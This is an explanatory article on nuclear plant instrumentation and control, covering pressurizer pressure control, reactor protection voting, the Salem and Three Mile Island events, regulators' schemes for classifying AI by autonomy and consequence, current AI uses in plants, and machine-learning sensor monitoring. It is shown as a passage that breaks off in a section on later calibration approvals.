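# AI in Nuclear Power Plant Control Systems and Control Rooms: Safety, Verification and Human Oversight

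## How is a nuclear plant controlled, and what does its safety rest on?

The instrumentation and control (I and C) of a nuclear power plant consists of the sensors, electronics, software and actuators that measure the state of the plant and act on it. Operators in a central control room supervise this equipment day and night and can work much of it by hand. Most of it follows fixed rules that engineers set in advance. For example, a valve opens when a circuit detects that a pressure has passed a limit. Researchers, vendors and plant owners now propose, test and in a few places use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of this work, including checking instruments, diagnosing faults, adjusting equipment and advising operators.

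Pressure in a pressurized water reactor, a very common type, illustrates most of how a nuclear plant is controlled and what its safety rests on. Water carries heat away from the core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling in bulk. A tank of water and steam, called the pressurizer, sets that pressure. Electric heaters boil some of the water to raise the pressure, and a spray of cooler water condenses some of the steam to lower it. If the pressure falls too far, a film of steam can form on the fuel and insulate it, and too much pressure can damage the vessel and pipes.

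### From the sensor to two separate systems

In reactors built by the US manufacturer Westinghouse, four transmitters measure the pressure, each feeding its own channel, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training manual *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual Section 10.2 Pressurizer Pressure Control System*. Their signals go to two systems. The control system keeps the plant at its intended operating point. The protection system shuts the reactor down, or starts emergency equipment, when the plant crosses a limit.

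The control system receives its copy of the signal through an isolation amplifier, which prevents a short circuit or stray voltage on the control side from travelling back to the protection side. A master controller then calculates the difference e between the measured pressure and a setpoint, normally 2235 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, about 150 atmospheres). Its output is the sum of three terms, one proportional to e, one to the accumulated e over time, and one to the rate at which e changes. Because of the accumulated term, a pressure that stays slightly high for long enough will open the spray valves, even if it never reaches their nominal opening point.

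| Pressure (psig) | Action | System |
|---|---|---|
| 2385 | Reactor trip (automatic shutdown) | Protection |
| 2335 | Relief valves open | Control |
| 2260 to 2310 | Spray valves open, from fully shut to fully open | Control |
| 2250 | Variable heaters go fully off | Control |
| 2235 | Normal setpoint | Control |
| 2220 | Variable heaters go fully on | Control |
| 2210 | Backup heaters come on | Control |
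| 1865 | Reactor trip | Protection |
| 1807 | Emergency water injection starts | Protection |

An operator can use a knob to move the pressure setpoint anywhere from 1700 to 2500 psig, and the heaters and sprays adjust the pressure to match. The trip limits do not change, because the circuits that enforce them are upstream of the isolation amplifier, where nothing an operator or controller does on the control side can affect them.

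### The vote

The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual Section 12.1 Reactor Protection System* describes what happens when pressure reaches the limit of 2385 psig. Each channel ends in a bistable, an electronic switch with two states. Below the limit, the bistable keeps a relay energized in each of two independent sets of logic circuits, train A and train B. At the limit, the bistable's output drops to zero, both relays release, and one contact opens in each train.

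If only one channel opens its contact, current still reaches the coil that holds the reactor trip breaker closed. When any second channel also opens its contact, the current stops, the breaker opens, the control-rod drives lose power and the rods drop into the core. Each train has its own breaker, and the two breakers are wired in series, so opening either one drops the rods.

One failed channel can't trip the reactor by itself or prevent a needed trip. If a channel fails and reads 2500 psig all day, its contacts open and the plant keeps running, but any one of the other three channels can now complete the vote. If the channel instead sticks at 2235 psig and the pressure really rises, three working channels remain, and two of them will trip the reactor.

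The two-out-of-four vote fails to detect a real overpressure only if at least three channels miss it. If each channel has a chance p of missing it and the channels fail independently, the probability of this is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴. For an illustrative p of 1 in 100, that is about 4 in a million. If each channel also has a 1 in 100 chance of showing a false high reading at a given moment, the chance of a false trip is about 6 in 10,000, because two channels must read high together. It would be about 4 in 100 if any single channel could trip the reactor.

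The control system's master controller normally uses channel I alone, with no such vote. If that channel fails high, the controller cuts the heaters and opens the sprays, and the true pressure falls. The relief valves stay shut because a second transmitter must also read high before either can open. The failed instrument has then both caused a disturbance and left the protection system with one fewer working channel. Westinghouse's design therefore requires the protection system to work even after a second, independent failure. If channel II is also stuck, channels III and IV can still trigger the low-pressure trip at 1865 psig. Meanwhile, the operator can use a selector switch to move the controller to a healthy channel.

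### Safety classes and design principles

The protection system backs up the pressure controller, but much less backs up the protection system itself. The NRC manual gives figures from risk studies of two US plants. Protection system failures contribute to only 6.3% of the calculated core-damage risk at Surry and 1.3% at Sequoyah, because the system fails so rarely. If it never worked, the calculated risk would rise by a factor of 1300 at Surry and 450 at Sequoyah.

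Regulators therefore rank functions and equipment by how much safety depends on them, and the rank determines how strictly a manufacturer must build and test them. Under guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the greater the safety significance of the hazard, the higher the integrity required. ONR prefers "integrity" to "reliability" because a failure rate alone leaves out robustness, tolerance of faults and freedom from systematic error. EDF Energy's *PCSR*, a safety report for the UK version of the EPR reactor, sorts functions into Categories A, B and C, and instrumentation and control systems into Classes 1, 2 and 3. It also calls for electrical and functional isolation wherever systems of different classes meet. In the older Westinghouse plants, the isolation amplifier provides this isolation.

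A few design principles underlie the ranks, and the pressure channels illustrate nearly all of them. Redundancy means having more equipment than the task needs, such as four transmitters or two trains. Independence keeps one event from affecting all of that equipment, so designers give each channel its own cable route, equipment rack and power supply. Diversity means detecting the same problem in different ways. A serious accident will generally push several quantities past their limits, and any of them can trip the reactor.

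Predictable behaviour includes how equipment fails and how it responds to tests. The trip logic needs current to keep the reactor running, so a loss of power, its most likely failure, shuts the reactor down. In the later, solid-state version, a built-in tester steps through every combination of tripped and untripped inputs. Four channels have only 16 combinations, and a technician can know the correct result for each beforehand.

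That kind of exhaustive check is possible only because the circuit is simple. In 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the British and American regulators, ONR and NRC, published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper likewise notes that engineering standards call for technology to be as simple as possible, so that engineers can analyse the ways it fails and few unknown ones remain. It adds that these standards were written without AI in mind.

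### How often protection fails, and why

The reliability of a system that mostly waits is usually measured by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails to act when needed. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability Study*, estimated this probability for Westinghouse protection systems from US operating records of 1984 to 1995. Their *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* reports a mean of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ for one common design, not counting any operator action. That is about one failure in 45,000 demands. If 100 such plants each needed one automatic trip a year, they could expect about one failure in 450 years.

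The analysts derived the estimate from failures of individual parts, because failed shutdowns are far too rare to count. They evaluated about 15,000 event records, worked out failure probabilities for breakers, circuit cards, bistables and other parts, and combined them in a fault tree, a diagram of which combinations of failures defeat the whole system. The uncertainty range is 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵, about a factor of ten.

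About 95% of the result comes from common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts together. Nearly half comes from the two cards, one in each train, that drive the breaker coils. The p³ in the voting calculation holds only if the channels fail independently. If two parts each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million demands. If just 5% of the failures have a shared cause, that rises to about 50 in a million, and adding a third identical part with the same weakness would barely help.

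The classic case occurred at the Salem plant in New Jersey on 25 February 1983. During a startup of Unit 1, the protection system correctly sent a trip signal, but both breakers stayed shut. NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued the same day, attributed the failure to a sticking mechanism in the undervoltage attachment, the part that opens the breaker when its coil loses current. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later. This worked because the manual signal, unlike the automatic one, also went to a second, different coil in each breaker, the shunt coil.

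Both breakers had also failed three days earlier, but nobody noticed because the operator had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal. The rods went in and the event looked normal. A later NRC account reports mechanical binding in both breakers on both dates, and NRC's *Issue 75* traces the trouble to wear from improper maintenance. Single breakers had stuck at several other plants in earlier years, and Westinghouse had sent out advice on cleaning and lubrication in 1974. Because both breakers were the same make and had the same poor maintenance, having two gave much less protection than it appeared to. The NRC afterwards required plants of this kind to connect the automatic signal to the shunt coil as well, which added diversity to a design that had relied on redundancy alone.

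### The operating crew

At Salem, the operators were also part of the protection. When Eide and colleagues included a manual trip in their analysis, the failure probability fell by about 75%, to 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, mainly because the manual signal bypasses the vulnerable driver cards. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) defines the control loop as all functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time, and includes the human operators in it. He divides their work into detection, diagnosis, planning and action.

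During normal operation, operators spend most of a shift watching trends, comparing redundant channels (a "channel check"), lining up equipment for tests and answering alarms. They usually respond to an alarm by following written instructions. For example, low pressurizer pressure sounds an alarm in the main control room because the plant's operating licence may then require the crew to act.

In an emergency, the pace of work changes, but the crew follows a written procedure. After a trip at a Westinghouse plant, the crew first confirms that the reactor has shut down, the turbine has stopped and the emergency electrical supplies have power, and checks whether emergency injection has started or needs to. A supervisor then reads the emergency procedure aloud, step by step, while operators check the instruments, report back and work the controls. They follow different branches of the procedure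 depending on what they find. Diagnosis is still hard because hundreds of indications may change together, some of them wrong, and the crew has to decide whether the procedure they are using fits the plant's actual condition.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, began with a fairly ordinary fault, a loss of feedwater. The pressure rose, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, and the reactor tripped as designed. The valve then stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. According to the NRC manual, an accidentally open relief valve amounts to a small break in the coolant circuit.

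The control panel's light for that valve went out when the electrical signal holding the valve open stopped, regardless of the valve's actual position. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve was shut. They also saw the water level in the pressurizer rising. Steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was forcing water up into it, but the operators had been trained to read a rising level as too much water in the system, so they throttled the emergency pumps, which had correctly started automatically, and about half the core melted.

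More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that operators had made errors, but that confusing procedures, poor training and a control room ill-suited to an emergency had contributed to them. The NRC then required direct indication of relief-valve position, a review of every plant's control room, and new emergency procedures that start from symptoms, so that a crew can protect the core before it knows what has broken. Licence applicants now also have to show that they have applied human factors engineering, the design of tasks, displays, procedures, staffing and training around what people can reliably do.

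Operators can correct failures or cause them, depending partly on the information they have. At Salem, the automatic equipment failed, and an operator with a clear signal and a separate path to the breakers corrected the failure within half a minute. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps worked, but a misleading light led the operators to override them. An AI adviser would give operators in such situations one more source of information.

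### What AI adds to the picture

The three regulators' paper defines AI as technologies that can learn from data or experience to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. For example, engineers might want to estimate pressurizer pressure from a dozen other readings, as a check on the transmitters. They take a flexible formula f with many adjustable numbers θ, supply past readings x and the recorded pressures y, and have a computer search for the θ that minimizes the sum of the squared errors, Σ(y − f(x; θ))². A neural network is a formula of this kind with a few hundred to many billions of adjustable numbers. The result is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from the data and not from a rule that someone wrote. Its training range is the set of plant conditions that the data represent. Outside that range, the fit gives no assurance about what f will return.

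Some learned components, like this one, return a number. A classifier returns a label, such as "stuck valve", "leak" or "failed sensor", often with a score for each. A language model produces text, and sometimes commands, by repeatedly predicting the next fragment from everything before it. Bye thinks regulators will have to treat these types differently. Testers can show to some extent that a conventional machine-learning algorithm gives the same output for the same input, so they can treat it much like other software. Language models can also hallucinate, producing fluent but false statements.

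A fixed model keeps the parameters it was tested with, but a model that keeps learning changes them in service, so earlier test results may soon no longer apply. Either kind may be hard to inspect. CNSC, ONR and NRC point out that reactor operators can memorize the plant's logic circuits and readily recognize when one malfunctions, whereas many AI systems give users little information about how inputs lead to an output.

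The regulators also distinguish automation from autonomy, two terms often used interchangeably. Automation performs a specific task according to preset rules, and their example is the reactor protection system. Autonomy is the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. The use of AI does not determine how autonomous a system is. A classifier that only suggests a diagnosis to the crew has very little autonomy, however complex its formula. A spray-valve controller that generated its own response to an unforeseen fault would have some autonomy, even if it controlled only two valves.

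## Where is AI used in nuclear plants now?

Most of the AI used in nuclear plants in 2026 searches documents, sorts reports, forecasts how fuel will behave or helps people inspect equipment. No well-documented deployment uses a learned component to operate a reactor or shut one down. Software that advises people monitoring the plant in real time is hard to classify.

### Inside and outside the control loop

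Bye, who works for the Halden project, an international research programme based in Norway, sorts uses of AI by where they sit in or outside the control loop. Basic process control, which includes the pressurizer's pressure controller, is at the centre. His example comes from the chemical industry, where engineers could not use a classic controller on a certain tank and trained a machine-learning agent to control the level instead. He says it worked perfectly. For a nuclear plant, he would want such an agent to have only a few inputs and a limited output, so that engineers can test it for that specific job, with separate safety systems ready if it fails.

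Those systems, including the protection system, form the safety loop. Engineers have traditionally relied on diversity, analogue backups and formal methods (mathematical proofs about what software will do) in this loop, and the industry has been wary of even ordinary digital equipment. Bye doesn't think this area is ready for AI.

The operator's loop also includes the control-room crew. AI could filter alarms for them when many sound at once, suggest a diagnosis, or guide them through a procedure. Everything else is offline work, such as maintenance planning, design and the review of past events. Its users are mostly engineers, who have time to check an answer before anyone acts on it. Some of these uses date to the 1990s, when the Halden project began using learned components to check instrument signals.

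A tool's place in this scheme depends on how people use it. Software that searches old event reports is offline when an engineer uses it to improve a maintenance plan. It enters the control loop if the plant connects it to a display that advises operators, or if experts elsewhere use its answers to change the process in real time. Bye argues that it then needs the same regulatory treatment as any other control-room adviser.

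An offline tool can also do harm, because bad maintenance advice can leave a hidden fault in equipment needed only in an emergency. The breakers at Salem stuck after poor maintenance, though no AI was involved.

### Consequence and autonomy

The 2024 paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC sorts AI systems by how serious a failure could be and how much the systems do without human involvement.

| | People decide, with help from AI | AI decides, with little or no human intervention |
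|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three | Region four |
| **Failure has minimal or no effect** | Region one | Region two |

In region three, someone can check the AI's output before acting on it, but the check has to be robust because a missed error could be serious. The regulators' examples are tools that help to design or maintain safety systems. In region four, there may be no time to check, so either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to limit the damage if it fails. The regulators' example is AI-optimised control and protection algorithms. The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and its chart does not quantify risk.

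The consequences of using AI can be less obvious than the chart suggests. The regulators imagine an AI system that studies turbine maintenance records and recommends dropping some tasks. The turbine is not a safety system, but a neglected turbine may trip more often, and turbine trips can trip the reactor, which puts more demands on the protection system. If 100 plants used the Westinghouse design that fails about once in 45,000 demands, and each had one automatic trip a year, they could expect a failure about every 450 years. With two trips a year each, they could expect one about every 225 years.

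NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers the years 2023 to 2027, adds a scale of what it calls "notional" levels:

- Level 0: no AI.
- Level 1, insight: AI helps with optimization, operational guidance or office work that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control.
- Level 2, collaboration: AI makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets and carries out each one.
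- Level 3, operation: AI decides and acts under human supervision.
- Level 4, fully autonomous: AI operates and adapts without relying on people.

The NRC scale combines autonomy with consequence. A program that files trivial paperwork entirely by itself stays at level 1 because nothing it does affects the plant. The same program belongs in region two on the three regulators' chart.

Neither scheme rates individual products, so placing a use on them takes some judgement. Five examples might go as follows.

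| Use | Bye's area | Region | NRC level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching documents for an engineer | Offline | One | 1 |
| Filing minor problem reports with no human review | Offline | Two | 1 |
| Flagging possible cracks for a weld inspector | Offline | Three | 2 |
| Suggesting a diagnosis to the control-room crew | Operator's loop | Three, nearing four if the crew has no time to check | 2 |
| Adjusting the pressurizer's heaters and sprays | Basic process control | Four | 3 |

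### Document search and problem reports

The widest rollout so far is of a search tool. On 18 August 2026 Atomic Canyon (2026), a Californian start-up, announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available across the North American fleet after a six-month pilot. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations helped to develop it. They chose Atomic Canyon through a competitive process, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026).

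NIVA has two working parts, one for general technical and regulatory questions and one for searching reports of past events. Its retrieval models turn each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A search can therefore find a relevant report that uses none of the searcher's words. The software then writes an answer from the records it finds and cites them. An engineer can check the citations, but this won't reveal an important record that the search missed.

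Atomic Canyon says users already see benefits but gives no measurements in its announcement. The tool's availability also doesn't show how widely it is used, and published figures conflict. The announcement credits one early user, Constellation Energy, with 26 reactors, while World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* counts 21. *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of an autumn report in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, says nearly all 94 operating US reactors can now bring AI into their work and most have started. It also credits Nuclearn, another vendor, with more than 65 American corporate customers. A year earlier, De Chant (2025), in *Nuclearn gets $10.5M to help the nuclear industry embrace AI*, reported the company's claim as more than 65 reactors worldwide. Nuclearn's July 2026 announcement mentions "dozens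 of reactors", so the summary has probably confused reactors with companies.

Ranking problem reports is a second established use. Plant staff write a condition report when they find something wrong, and the plant's corrective action programme ranks it and decides what to do. The International Atomic Energy Agency's September 2025 review, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, found that most proposed AI applications were still pilots, but several plants were already using AI to rank condition reports. The software can also find features that many reports share. Nuclearn sells a product for corrective action programmes. The tool is low-risk if a person still reads the reports it ranks low, because a mistake then causes some delay. If nobody reads them, a mistake could leave a fault in safety equipment unnoticed.

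None of these tools is described as able to move a valve, change a trip limit or send any other command to the plant. Bye notes that nuclear plants have no direct link between their administrative and live systems, though a weak indirect link may exist. Plants thus keep these tools away from the controls mainly through how they build their networks and assign decisions, with no visible role for an AI-specific ban. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, says in the Russian summary that people will have to stay involved in running plants for the foreseeable future because the decisions are high-risk and strictly regulated.

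Atomic Canyon plans to pilot the next version of NIVA, a troubleshooting assistant, later in 2026. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes it as a step from finding documents to helping engineers diagnose equipment. *Applying AI in the Nuclear Industry* (Czeszumska, 2025) showed an EPRI prototype of such a tool. Given a report that an air compressor had begun surging under load, the prototype produced a table of possible causes, such as a clogged inlet filter. For each cause, the table cited the supporting page of the manual and listed a check, which an engineer still has to carry out.

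### Weld inspection and fuel planning

During refuelling outages, inspectors use ultrasound to look for cracks in welds and in the places where tubes pass through the top of the reactor vessel. Most of the data show nothing wrong. Czeszumska lists fatigue, distraction and the lack of an independent review among the reasons inspectors have missed flaws. In EPRI's system, an on-site computer processes the recordings and flags suspicious regions. A qualified inspector reviews those regions and makes the decision.

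EPRI reports that the analysis of a full vessel head takes under three hours this way. The IAEA cites an EPRI report on one US field trial in which the analysis took four hours with AI and four days without it. Both figures come from the developer, and speeding up the analysis is easier than making sure it catches every crack. An inspector who looks only at flagged regions will not find a crack that the software missed.

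In EPRI's proposed qualification test, the developers would freeze the model and run it on recordings of known flaws. The model would fail if it missed a single flawed region. If it passed, a human candidate would review the flagged areas, under the usual limits for missed flaws and false calls. EPRI says that it has tried the model on more than five times the data a conventional procedure would need, and that the model flagged the flaws accurately. Czeszumska concludes that the software and inspector together should be able to qualify, but they have not yet done so.

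Owners of boiling water reactors also use machine-learning models to plan fuel. Physics codes predict how close the fuel will come to its thermal limits, and instruments later measure how close it came. A neural network learns the difference and corrects the next prediction. Another model forecasts how much water the steam will carry towards the turbine, where it can damage components and increase workers' radiation exposure. According to the IAEA, planners use that forecast both to design the next fuel load and to schedule operations in the current cycle. The forecast therefore influences how a running reactor operates, though over a longer period than the real-time control in Bye's definition.

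### Advice to people watching the plant

In July 2026 Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor readings with work orders, operator logs and procedures to help staff diagnose alarms in real time. The company says the tool is "already live at several nuclear plants", but names none of them. Its announcement describes the users mostly as engineers. The tool is offline if they use a diagnosis to schedule a repair for next week, but it becomes part of the control loop, however it is labelled, if they call the control room and the crew acts on the diagnosis.

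South Korea has a similar borderline case. Dong-Ilbo's *원전 안전도 AI 시대… 세계 첫 생성형 AI 운영* (2026) describes two systems at Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the country's only nuclear operator. One is Hy-NuRI, a language model that answers staff questions from company records, on a network cut off from the outside. The other watches for early signs of trouble from a central room that monitors all the country's plants. KHNP credits it with catching 11 problems that could have stopped generation and with saving about 168 billion won. These are the company's own figures, and they do not show how many false warnings staff received. The central room is not a plant control room, but its warnings led to action at running plants.

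KHNP also has software, called TOSS, that advises operators directly. According to ZDNet Korea's *한수원, 인적오류 ‘제로’ 도전…발전소 운전원지원시스템(TOSS) 본격 운영*, it began full operation at Saeul 1 and 2 in March 2026, after simulator tests and a two-month trial, and four older units already had a version. TOSS monitors the plant continuously, warns operators when a condition in the operating rules is no longer met, and gives them instructions for checking and responding. KHNP plans to have it in 16 units by 2027. But the published description is of software that applies decision logic, and nothing in it suggests a learned component, so TOSS is evidence that operators can get live computer advice without AI.

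The clearest claim of AI near a control room comes from China. An annex to the IAEA report describes how the China Nuclear Power Engineering Company would arrange an "intelligent" plant. Operators and the conventional control system would still control the equipment. A separate system would analyse plant data and present its findings to the operators. Data would flow only one way to the emergency and management systems.

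Most of this is a proposal, but the annex lists a decision-making system called Fuxi among applications already deployed in commercial plants. One of Fuxi's five listed purposes is "intelligent patrol inspection in main control room during plant operation". The annex does not name the plants or explain what the patrol does, and the only results it reports are "positive outcomes". It also states that developers still cannot validate some AI applications before handing them over to plant owners.

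Nuclearn says it has customers in Canada, and Ontario Power Generation sat on the oversight committee for the US industry's language-model pilot. Neither fact shows that Canadian plants use AI in their control rooms. The evidence is too limited to determine what AI Canadian plants use, and it does not cover France or Japan.

Trials outside operating power plants have gone further. The IAEA describes an AI fault-detection aid that researchers installed on a full-scope simulator, a replica control room connected to a computer model of the plant. An assessment of crew performance there was positive. Other researchers have given operator tasks to language models or run tests at Purdue University's small research reactor. Researchers can safely test dangerous faults on a simulator, but a successful simulator trial does not count as deployment in a plant.

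### The empty cells

Among these cases, there is no documented use of AI in a commercial nuclear plant for basic process control or the safety loop, two of Bye's four areas. None of the cases falls in region four of the regulators' chart or at level 3 or 4 of the NRC scale. The operator's loop is harder to assess because Equipment AI, KHNP's early-warning system and Fuxi may each belong there, depending on who acts on their output and how quickly. Unpublished uses, or uses in countries with less coverage, could change these findings.

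Some organisations want AI to run reactors. In September 2025, De Chant wrote that no one was proposing this. By February 2026, POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) had reported on PROMETHEUS, a project in which Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker Nvidia aim to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* describes an IAEA symposium where speakers, including a US Department of Energy official, described a future in which AI designs, builds and runs plants. Neither account reports a reactor running this way. Bye can imagine regulators accepting full autonomy where even the worst accident would harm few people, such as at a remote underground site or on the moon. He expects them to keep requiring some form of human oversight at ordinary industrial plants.

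## Can machine learning check instruments and detect faults?

The control and protection systems both depend on accurate instruments. Technicians in US plants normally check the instruments by hand. They isolate a transmitter from the process, sometimes remove it, and feed it a series of known inputs, according to *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, a report from the US government laboratory PNNL. Plants have traditionally done this at every refuelling outage.

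Most of these checks find nothing to correct. *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, a 2006 survey that the University of Tennessee wrote for the NRC, cites studies in which fewer than 5% of the 50 to 150 channels calibrated needed maintenance. Each calibration cost roughly $900 to $2,000. A transmitter that starts to drift a month after an outage can go unnoticed until the next outage, and technicians may introduce a fault when they handle a working instrument.

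The alternative is online monitoring, in which a computer estimates what each instrument should read and subtracts the estimate from the actual reading. Engineers call the difference the residual, and a residual that stays large suggests that the instrument has drifted. "Online" means that the data come from a running plant, though engineers may well analyse them only once every three months.

The estimate can come from the average of several transmitters that measure the same thing, or from a model that has learned how the readings of different instruments normally vary together. An average can't reveal a drift that all the transmitters share. This happened at Millstone Unit 3 in Connecticut in 1987, when oil slowly leaked from the sealed sensing modules of a group of pressure transmitters and they all drifted in the same direction. The plant stayed within its design limits, and according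 to the NRC survey, no other case is known. A model that also uses temperatures, flows and levels could have detected that the pressure readings were no longer consistent with the others.

### Comparing a reading with stored plant states

One widely used kind of model keeps a library of past plant states. Each stored state sᵢ lists what every sensor read at one moment. When a new set of readings x arrives, the computer measures its distance d from each stored state, where d² is the sum of the squared differences, sensor by sensor. It then gives that state a weight:

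wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/2h²)

The estimate is the weighted mean of the stored states, Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ. The bandwidth h sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Statisticians call this method kernel regression.

Suppose three sensors measure related quantities on the same scale, and the library holds only two states, (100, 100, 100) and (102, 102, 102). The plant is in the first state, but the third sensor has drifted upwards by 2, so the readings are (100, 100, 102). With h = 1, the calculation goes as follows.

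| Stored state | d² | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100, 100) | 0 + 0 + 4 = 4 | e⁻² ≈ 0.135 | 88% |
| (102, 102, 102) | 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 | e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018 | 12% |

The estimate is about 100.24 for every sensor. The third sensor's residual is therefore 1.76, although it has drifted by 2.00, and the two healthy sensors seem to read 0.24 too low. The drifting input pulls the estimate towards itself, an effect engineers call spillover.

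Spillover can cause missed faults and false alarms. If the calibration limit is a residual of 1.8, the model will miss a drift of 2.0 that should have triggered a calibration. If the limit is 0.2, for a more precise instrument, technicians will check two healthy instruments. The size of the effect depends on the developer's choices. With h = 2 in the same example, the drift appears as only 1.25 and the healthy sensors seem wrong by 0.75. With h = 1 but ten sensors instead of three, the nine healthy readings outweigh the bad one and the spillover almost disappears. The NRC survey likewise finds that larger models generally have less spillover. But adding weakly related sensors makes the estimates noisier, so most models use fewer than 30 signals.

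A plain average also has spillover, and more of it in this example. The mean of 100, 100 and 102 is 100.67, so the drift of 2 shows up as 1.33. An engineer can allow for this in advance, because an average of three sensors always understates a single sensor's drift by exactly a third. The kernel model's error, however, depends on the library, the bandwidth and the current readings.

The kernel model works well when the plant itself changes. If such a change raises all three readings to 102, the second stored state gets nearly all the weight and the estimate is 101.995, leaving a residual of only 0.005.

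The best-known commercial method in this family is the Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET), from Argonne National Laboratory in the US. It uses a proprietary measure of similarity instead of the simple distance and corrects for stored states that resemble one another. Neural networks can do the same job, as in the Halden project's PEANO system.

### What the library has to contain

Every estimate in the simple version is a blend of stored states, so it can never lie outside the range of values that the library holds. If the plant moves to (110, 110, 110), the estimate stays at about 102 and all three healthy sensors appear to have failed. The training data therefore have to cover every condition in which the plant will use the model. (Detecting inputs outside that range is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

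The data must also be free of errors. Suppose the third sensor had already drifted when engineers built the library, so they stored (100, 100, 102) as a normal state. The new reading matches that state exactly, so that state gets a weight of 1. The third sensor's residual drops from 1.76 to 0.23, which means one bad record hides almost all of the drift.

A well-run plant spends nearly all its time close to full power, so even perfect records cover little else. The pressurizer transmitters sit near 2235 psig for months, yet they most need to be accurate at 2385 or 1865 psig, where they trip the reactor. A transmitter can be accurate at one pressure and wrong at another. Engineers call this the single-point problem and handle it by adding an error allowance derived from old calibration records. Averaging methods have the same problem.

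### From residual to repair

A plant's monitoring programme sorts each instrument's residuals into three bands. In the first, the instrument is acceptable. In the second, technicians calibrate it at the next outage. In the third, the plant declares it inoperable and has to act at once.

The outer limit comes from the calculation that sets the trip points. That calculation already assumes some drift between calibrations, as well as some error in the calibration itself. Call the combined allowance D, the uncertainty of the model's estimate M, and the single-point allowance P. The largest residual that the plant can tolerate is then:

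L = √(D² − M² − P²)

If D is 1.0% of the instrument's range, M is 0.6% and P is negligible, L is 0.8%. If M grows to 0.9%, L shrinks to about 0.44%, and the plant will pull many instruments that are still within their real allowance. In the NRC survey's illustration of a slowly drifting sensor, a less certain model brings the repair date forward by almost a year. Plants that check only at intervals lose more of the allowance, because a sensor may go on drifting until the next check. With an 18-month fuel cycle and a check every three months, they can use only 15/18 of the drift term.

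### What the NRC accepted in 2000

EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring of Instrument Channel Performance* (1998) asked the NRC to let plants rely on this kind of monitoring instead of calibrating every safety-related transmitter in every fuel cycle. In each cycle, plants would calibrate one transmitter from each redundant group, in rotation, along with any that the monitoring had flagged. They would calibrate every transmitter at least once in eight years.

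The NRC's staff objected at first that relying on monitoring could make plants less safe. Monitoring doesn't test an instrument over its full range, including the trip point. It compares the instrument with an estimate that is less accurate than a test instrument and can't be traced to a national measurement standard. Technicians would also look at the hardware less often. EPRI replied that the staff should judge the method as a whole, because a slightly less accurate check that runs all year finds a bad transmitter sooner than an accurate check at the next outage. The V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina reported eight years of good experience with monitoring, though its method was based on averaging.

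In July 2000 the staff agreed that the general concept was acceptable and that, overall, it gave higher assurance throughout the operating cycle. They attached 14 conditions for any plant that wanted longer intervals. Among them were these:

- The plant must put a number on the uncertainty of the estimates and account for it in its monitoring limits or trip-point calculations.
- The limits must give high confidence, at a level the NRC writes as 95%/95%, that an accepted instrument has drifted no further than the trip-point calculation assumes.
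- The algorithm must tell a real change in the process from drift in the instrument, or the plant must have procedures that make up for it.
- Instruments that normally sit at the very top or bottom of their range stay out of the programme, unless the plant can justify including them.
- The monitoring equipment must remain isolated from the safety instruments.
- The plant must verify and validate the software, and must test all its functions with simulated signals of known accuracy before each scheduled use.

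EPRI's report described two algorithms for making the estimate. The NRC reviewed neither and left the choice to the plants. Olshan's *Summary of Meeting to Discuss the Staff's Review of EPRI Topical Report* (2000) records that EPRI presented MSET to the staff, but the staff made no finding on it.

The 2006 survey came out of the same process. It is the first of three volumes that the NRC commissioned to guide its reviewers through the methods once plants began submitting applications. It lists assumptions that still needed to be verified, including the two about training data, and its foreword states that the survey is not an endorsement of any method.

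The NRC now cites these two documents as precedents for AI. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, describes them as previous evaluations of machine learning that inform "the process and requirements for modern AI use cases". That description is generous to the first document. Its conditions are a useful list of what any algorithm would have to achieve, but the NRC did not find in either document that a learned algorithm achieves it.

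### Do later approvals rely on learned models?

For a while, the first approvals for longer intervals between instrument calibrations seemed likely to rely on machine learning. By 2005, six US plants had tried a commercial kernel-based system, and Palo Verde in Arizona was using another on all three of its reactors. V.C. Summer was expected to apply for longer intervals that year. Palo Verde's owner had not decided whether the savings would justify an application.

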